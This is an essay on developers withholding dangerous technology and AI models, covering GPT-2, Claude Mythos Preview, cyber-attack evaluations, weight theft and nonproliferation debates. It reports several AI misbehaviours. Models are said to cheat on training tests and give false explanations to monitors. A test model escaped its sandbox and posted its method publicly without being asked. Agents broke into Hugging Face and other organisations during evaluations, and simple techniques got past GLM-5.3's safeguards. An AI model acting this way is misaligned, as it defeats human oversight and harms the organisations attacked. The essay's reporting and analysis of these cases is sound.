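The original figures don't include any benefit from being the only one with the technology. Under open keeping, the holder has it alone for an expected 4.9 years. If the benefit of each of those years equals the harm of a matched year, both thresholds fall considerably. The northern Maori tribes used their short monopoly to conquer and enslave their neighbours, so a monopoly can evidently be worth a great deal to its holder. But by some estimates the wars reduced New Zealand's native population by more than a quarter, and somebody who cared about everyone's losses would count the conquest as a harm of keeping the weapon.

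The model also omits accidents and theft. A holder that keeps the technology runs these risks for all 20 years, whereas one that pledges unconditionally runs none from its own stock. Including them favours giving the technology up. The effect in the table is small because the assumed harm is small, but for something like an infectious organism it could outweigh every other factor.

The model also leaves out a consideration that favours keeping the technology. It assumes harm builds up year by year, but a country could lose its independence in a single war. If a rival could conquer the holder within a few months, a two-year gap might be as bad as a ten-year one, and the conditional pledge would lose most of its advantage.

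The comparison also leaves out keeping the technology in secret. Suppose secrecy keeps h at 0.10 and the holder reveals its weapon as soon as the rival has one. The holder is then never unarmed, and its expected loss is 11.4 instead of 15.1. An unconditional pledge would beat this only when k is below about 1.5, and a conditional pledge only when k is below about 4.3. But the holder would have to prevent serious leaks for many years, which the American government did not manage even during the war.

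Finally, most technologies have more than one possible rival. The last two rows of the table assume independent rivals with equal rates and count the years after the first success. The thresholds fall because somebody is likely to succeed fairly soon whatever the holder does. Those rows also assume that a pledge slows every rival. If there are two rivals and the pledge slows only one, the thresholds drop to about 1.1 for the unconditional pledge and 1.7 for the conditional one.

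## AI models withheld by their developers

A company that trains an unusually dangerous AI model rarely stays ahead for long, because several rivals are trying to build something similar. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Others keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Occasionally a developer withholds a model, neither publishing its weights nor giving customers access to it.

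### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It published a paper and a smaller version of the model, which was 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. In May it released a larger version and began calling its approach a staged release. In August it released a version half the size of the full model.

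By then others had replicated GPT-2, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* mentions conversations with more than five such groups. Some developers followed OpenAI's example of restraint. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, decided not to release the large version, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University disagreed. They released the weights of a full-sized copy and pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. As with the unilateralist's curse, one group was enough to undo the restraint of the others. But the groups that replicated GPT-2 had OpenAI's paper to work from, so they were not reinventing it from nothing.

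OpenAI released the full model that November, after a nine-month delay. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports no strong evidence of misuse so far, and concedes that motivated people could replicate language models without OpenAI's help. During the delay, the company's partners at Cornell University found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the August version (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72), which made OpenAI more willing to release it. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought the staged release was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but said it might set a precedent.

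### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

For seven years, hardly any developers followed the precedent. They preferred to test their models, add safeguards and then release them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

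It could also write programs to exploit them. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that it succeeded in 72% of attempts against one part of the Firefox browser, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's previous best model. The test left out Firefox's other layers of defence, and the successes mostly relied on two flaws that Mozilla has since repaired.

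Anthropic opened the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic expected others to have similar models soon, and it wanted the partners to find and fix flaws in their software first. This was a limited kind of shared control, because other organisations could use the model but only Anthropic decided which ones.

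Mint pointed out that Anthropic had built the model and run the tests, and that it stood to gain if people thought the model was brilliant. Partners would pay five times the price of the previous model once their free use ran out. Mint still found the warning credible, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined the project.

Outside measurements support about half of Anthropic's claim. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The partners had reported many more flaws than usual, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a program that people had already checked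 very heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### How long the lead lasted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tested many of them on the same simulated attack. The attack is a 32-step takeover of a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The simulated company has no staff defending it, and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so the result applies only to small and weakly defended networks.

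| Model | Result published | Weights | Attacks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Private | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | Private | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | May 2026 | Private | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Public | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Public | 1 of 10 | 17 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the attack, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI had almost certainly started training it before Anthropic's announcement, so it reinvented the capability independently, without first learning from Anthropic that the attack was possible. However, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 matched only the early version of Mythos Preview. The partners had a stronger version, and Shah (2026) quotes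 AISI's results for it in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. This version also completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that no other model had completed the second simulation.

OpenAI could put safeguards on GPT-5.5 and block users who misused it. Nobody can reliably do either once a model's weights are public, so a withheld model's lead over open-weight models matters more for public safety than its lead over other private models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best private models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had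 been six to ten months. AISI warned that the gap did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps of April.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reports that the model completed the simulated attack once. On average it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading American models did so for about 20. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights.

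Another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. If they are right, Anthropic's lead over open-weight models lasted four or five months. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Epoch AI has published a less alarming estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best private models of six to seven months earlier. That would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

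The private models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulation with stronger security and no route planted by its designers. With their safeguards switched off, two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the simulation took five months to design and build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they will be able to solve it by the middle of 2027, so defenders have a new deadline while they are still preparing for the previous one.

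### Whether the repairs kept up

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, from over 15 countries, to the project and forecast that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months. By then the hard part was checking each flaw, telling the software's maintainers, writing a repair and getting users to install it. In April, according to Understanding AI, 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme for security professionals who could prove their identity.

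A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, often publish a fix some time before it reaches their users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent out. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws and built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. A head start is therefore effectively shorter than it looks, because defenders are safe only after the fix is installed on the machines that need it, while attackers can begin as soon as it is public.

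Governments may not want every software flaw fixed. Mint noted that the United States keeps a secret stock of them for spying and sabotage, and that Project Glasswing could make much of that stock useless.

### Copying answers and stealing weights

A rival can also catch up through leaks. One method, called distillation, is to train a model on another model's answers to a great many questions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's model Fable. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 does well on general tests and poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block most requests for help with serious attacks, so Moonshot would have had few such answers to copy. This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may have put less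 work into hacking, and the accusation comes from a government with a commercial interest in the outcome.

If the explanation is right, a developer can sell a model widely and still withhold part of what it knows. It can withhold more by limiting who can query the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The other method is to steal the weights. A thief who copies them has the finished model, whereas a spy who copies the plans of a bomb still has to produce uranium or plutonium. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal a developer's weights, including bribing staff and breaking into buildings. They thought no developer could yet keep out the most capable states. Trusted users can also leak weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them on a public forum about a week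 later. Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview on servers run by Anthropic and a few cloud companies, so most of them have no copy of the weights that could be stolen or leaked.

### Promises that depend on a lead

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic dropped this promise in the revised policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under that policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

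Anthropic's new promise is weaker than an ordinary conditional pledge, because it lapses as soon as a rival comes close, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as close. GPT-5.5 appeared within weeks of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic will probably seldom have a lead it considers significant.

A good argument for the change is that a company that pauses while its competitors carry on may delay nobody and leave the most dangerous models to less careful developers. But each competitor can use the same argument, and a company that earns more by staying ahead has a motive to believe that others are catching up. The argument also covers only part of the danger, because a pause prevents accidents with the company's own models whatever its rivals are doing.

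Even when Anthropic was ahead, it withheld only a model's release and continued training. In June it released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as modestly better than Mythos Preview. Business Today reports, however, that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the release planned for October because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI kept the base model, the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, so that it could train it further. South Africa similarly kept the uranium when it took its bombs apart. By 1 December AISI had already tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

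### The dispute over internal models

In April, Understanding AI suggested that companies might start keeping their best models for themselves. By November, some employees of AI companies were arguing for this. Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release* summarises a report by Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They were worried that models were learning to cheat on the tests used to train them, and that the most advanced ones gave false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some wanted future models to stay internal, others wanted the companies to stop training new ones, and others thought the problems could be solved.

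Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. The reporting relies on unnamed people and a single news outlet, though the companies' replies suggest the discussion was real.

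Developers also have a commercial reason to use a withheld model internally. If the model can speed up research, its developer can use it to build the next one while competitors use weaker tools. A company that withholds its best model may therefore extend its lead, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is withholding the model out of caution.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for common limits. These would help with the weakness in Anthropic's policy, since no company would fall behind by stopping. But every leading developer would need to join, just as Fermi and Rabi's proposal needed Moscow to join, and somebody would have to check what happens inside the companies. So far, the heads of the main American companies have promised the White House to "self-police". The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told reporters that he hopes for a global agreement and will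 put it at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

### Whether anyone can stop the spread

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, borrows heavily from nuclear policy. It proposes nonproliferation to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced computer chips much as they track uranium, and developers would secure their models' weights and build in safeguards.

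"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts a kind of deterrence between great powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and later perhaps with attacks on data centres. Because the threat targets a state still building the technology, it is closer to preventive war than to nuclear deterrence, and rivals may again misjudge a project they cannot see. A leading state could remove the reason for an attack by stopping training, but only if its rivals could confirm that it had stopped.

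Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that controls of this kind cannot last. The first model with a new ability is extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, so governments would have to monitor more and more people using ever smaller computers. She would rather use the time before matching models become widespread, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. Project Glasswing follows this plan closely.

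In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already too widespread to contain. They also think that trying to contain it is dangerous, because it concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone else unprepared if the controls fail. They favour defences that work no matter who has the models.

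The evidence from 2026 supports Toner's position better than the other two. A gap of several months is too short to rely on nonproliferation alone, but it let the partners find thousands of flaws before attackers had an open-weight model as good as GLM-5.3. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that a different policy, with stricter chip controls and less distillation, would have lengthened the gap. They may be right, although the gap narrowed while the United States was already restricting exports of its best chips to China. Narayanan and Kapoor could point to Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July.

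### Where the comparison with weapons fails

An AI model that can break into a network can also repair one, write ordinary software or do mathematics, whereas nuclear weapons have almost no civilian use. Axios reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Giving up such a model permanently would mean losing far more benefits than giving up a germ weapon would. It would also be hard to give up only the dangerous abilities. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so a company that promised never to build models that are better at hacking might also have to stop building models that are better at programming.

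Copies are also almost free. A stolen bomb is only one bomb, but anyone with a model's weights can make as many copies as their computers can run. AISI stresses that a developer cannot recall weights it has published. Running the copies is cheap too. AISI estimated that an attempt at its 32-step attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A pledge to destroy a model is very hard to verify because a model is a file that can be copied. Inspectors in South Africa could weigh the uranium and compare it with the plant's records, but a developer that deleted every copy of a model in front of inspectors might have another on a disk elsewhere. Even an honest developer would still have its staff, training data and chips, and could probably train a replacement within months. Inspectors would do better to watch the chips, which are expensive and hard to hide when thousands of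 them run together.

Unlike a bomb in a guarded store, an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Anthropic's researchers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a closed test system and send one of them a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and one of those models had never been released. A promise not to release a model would have prevented none of this. To prevent it, a developer would have to promise not to train the model, or not to test it on any computer that can reach the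 internet.
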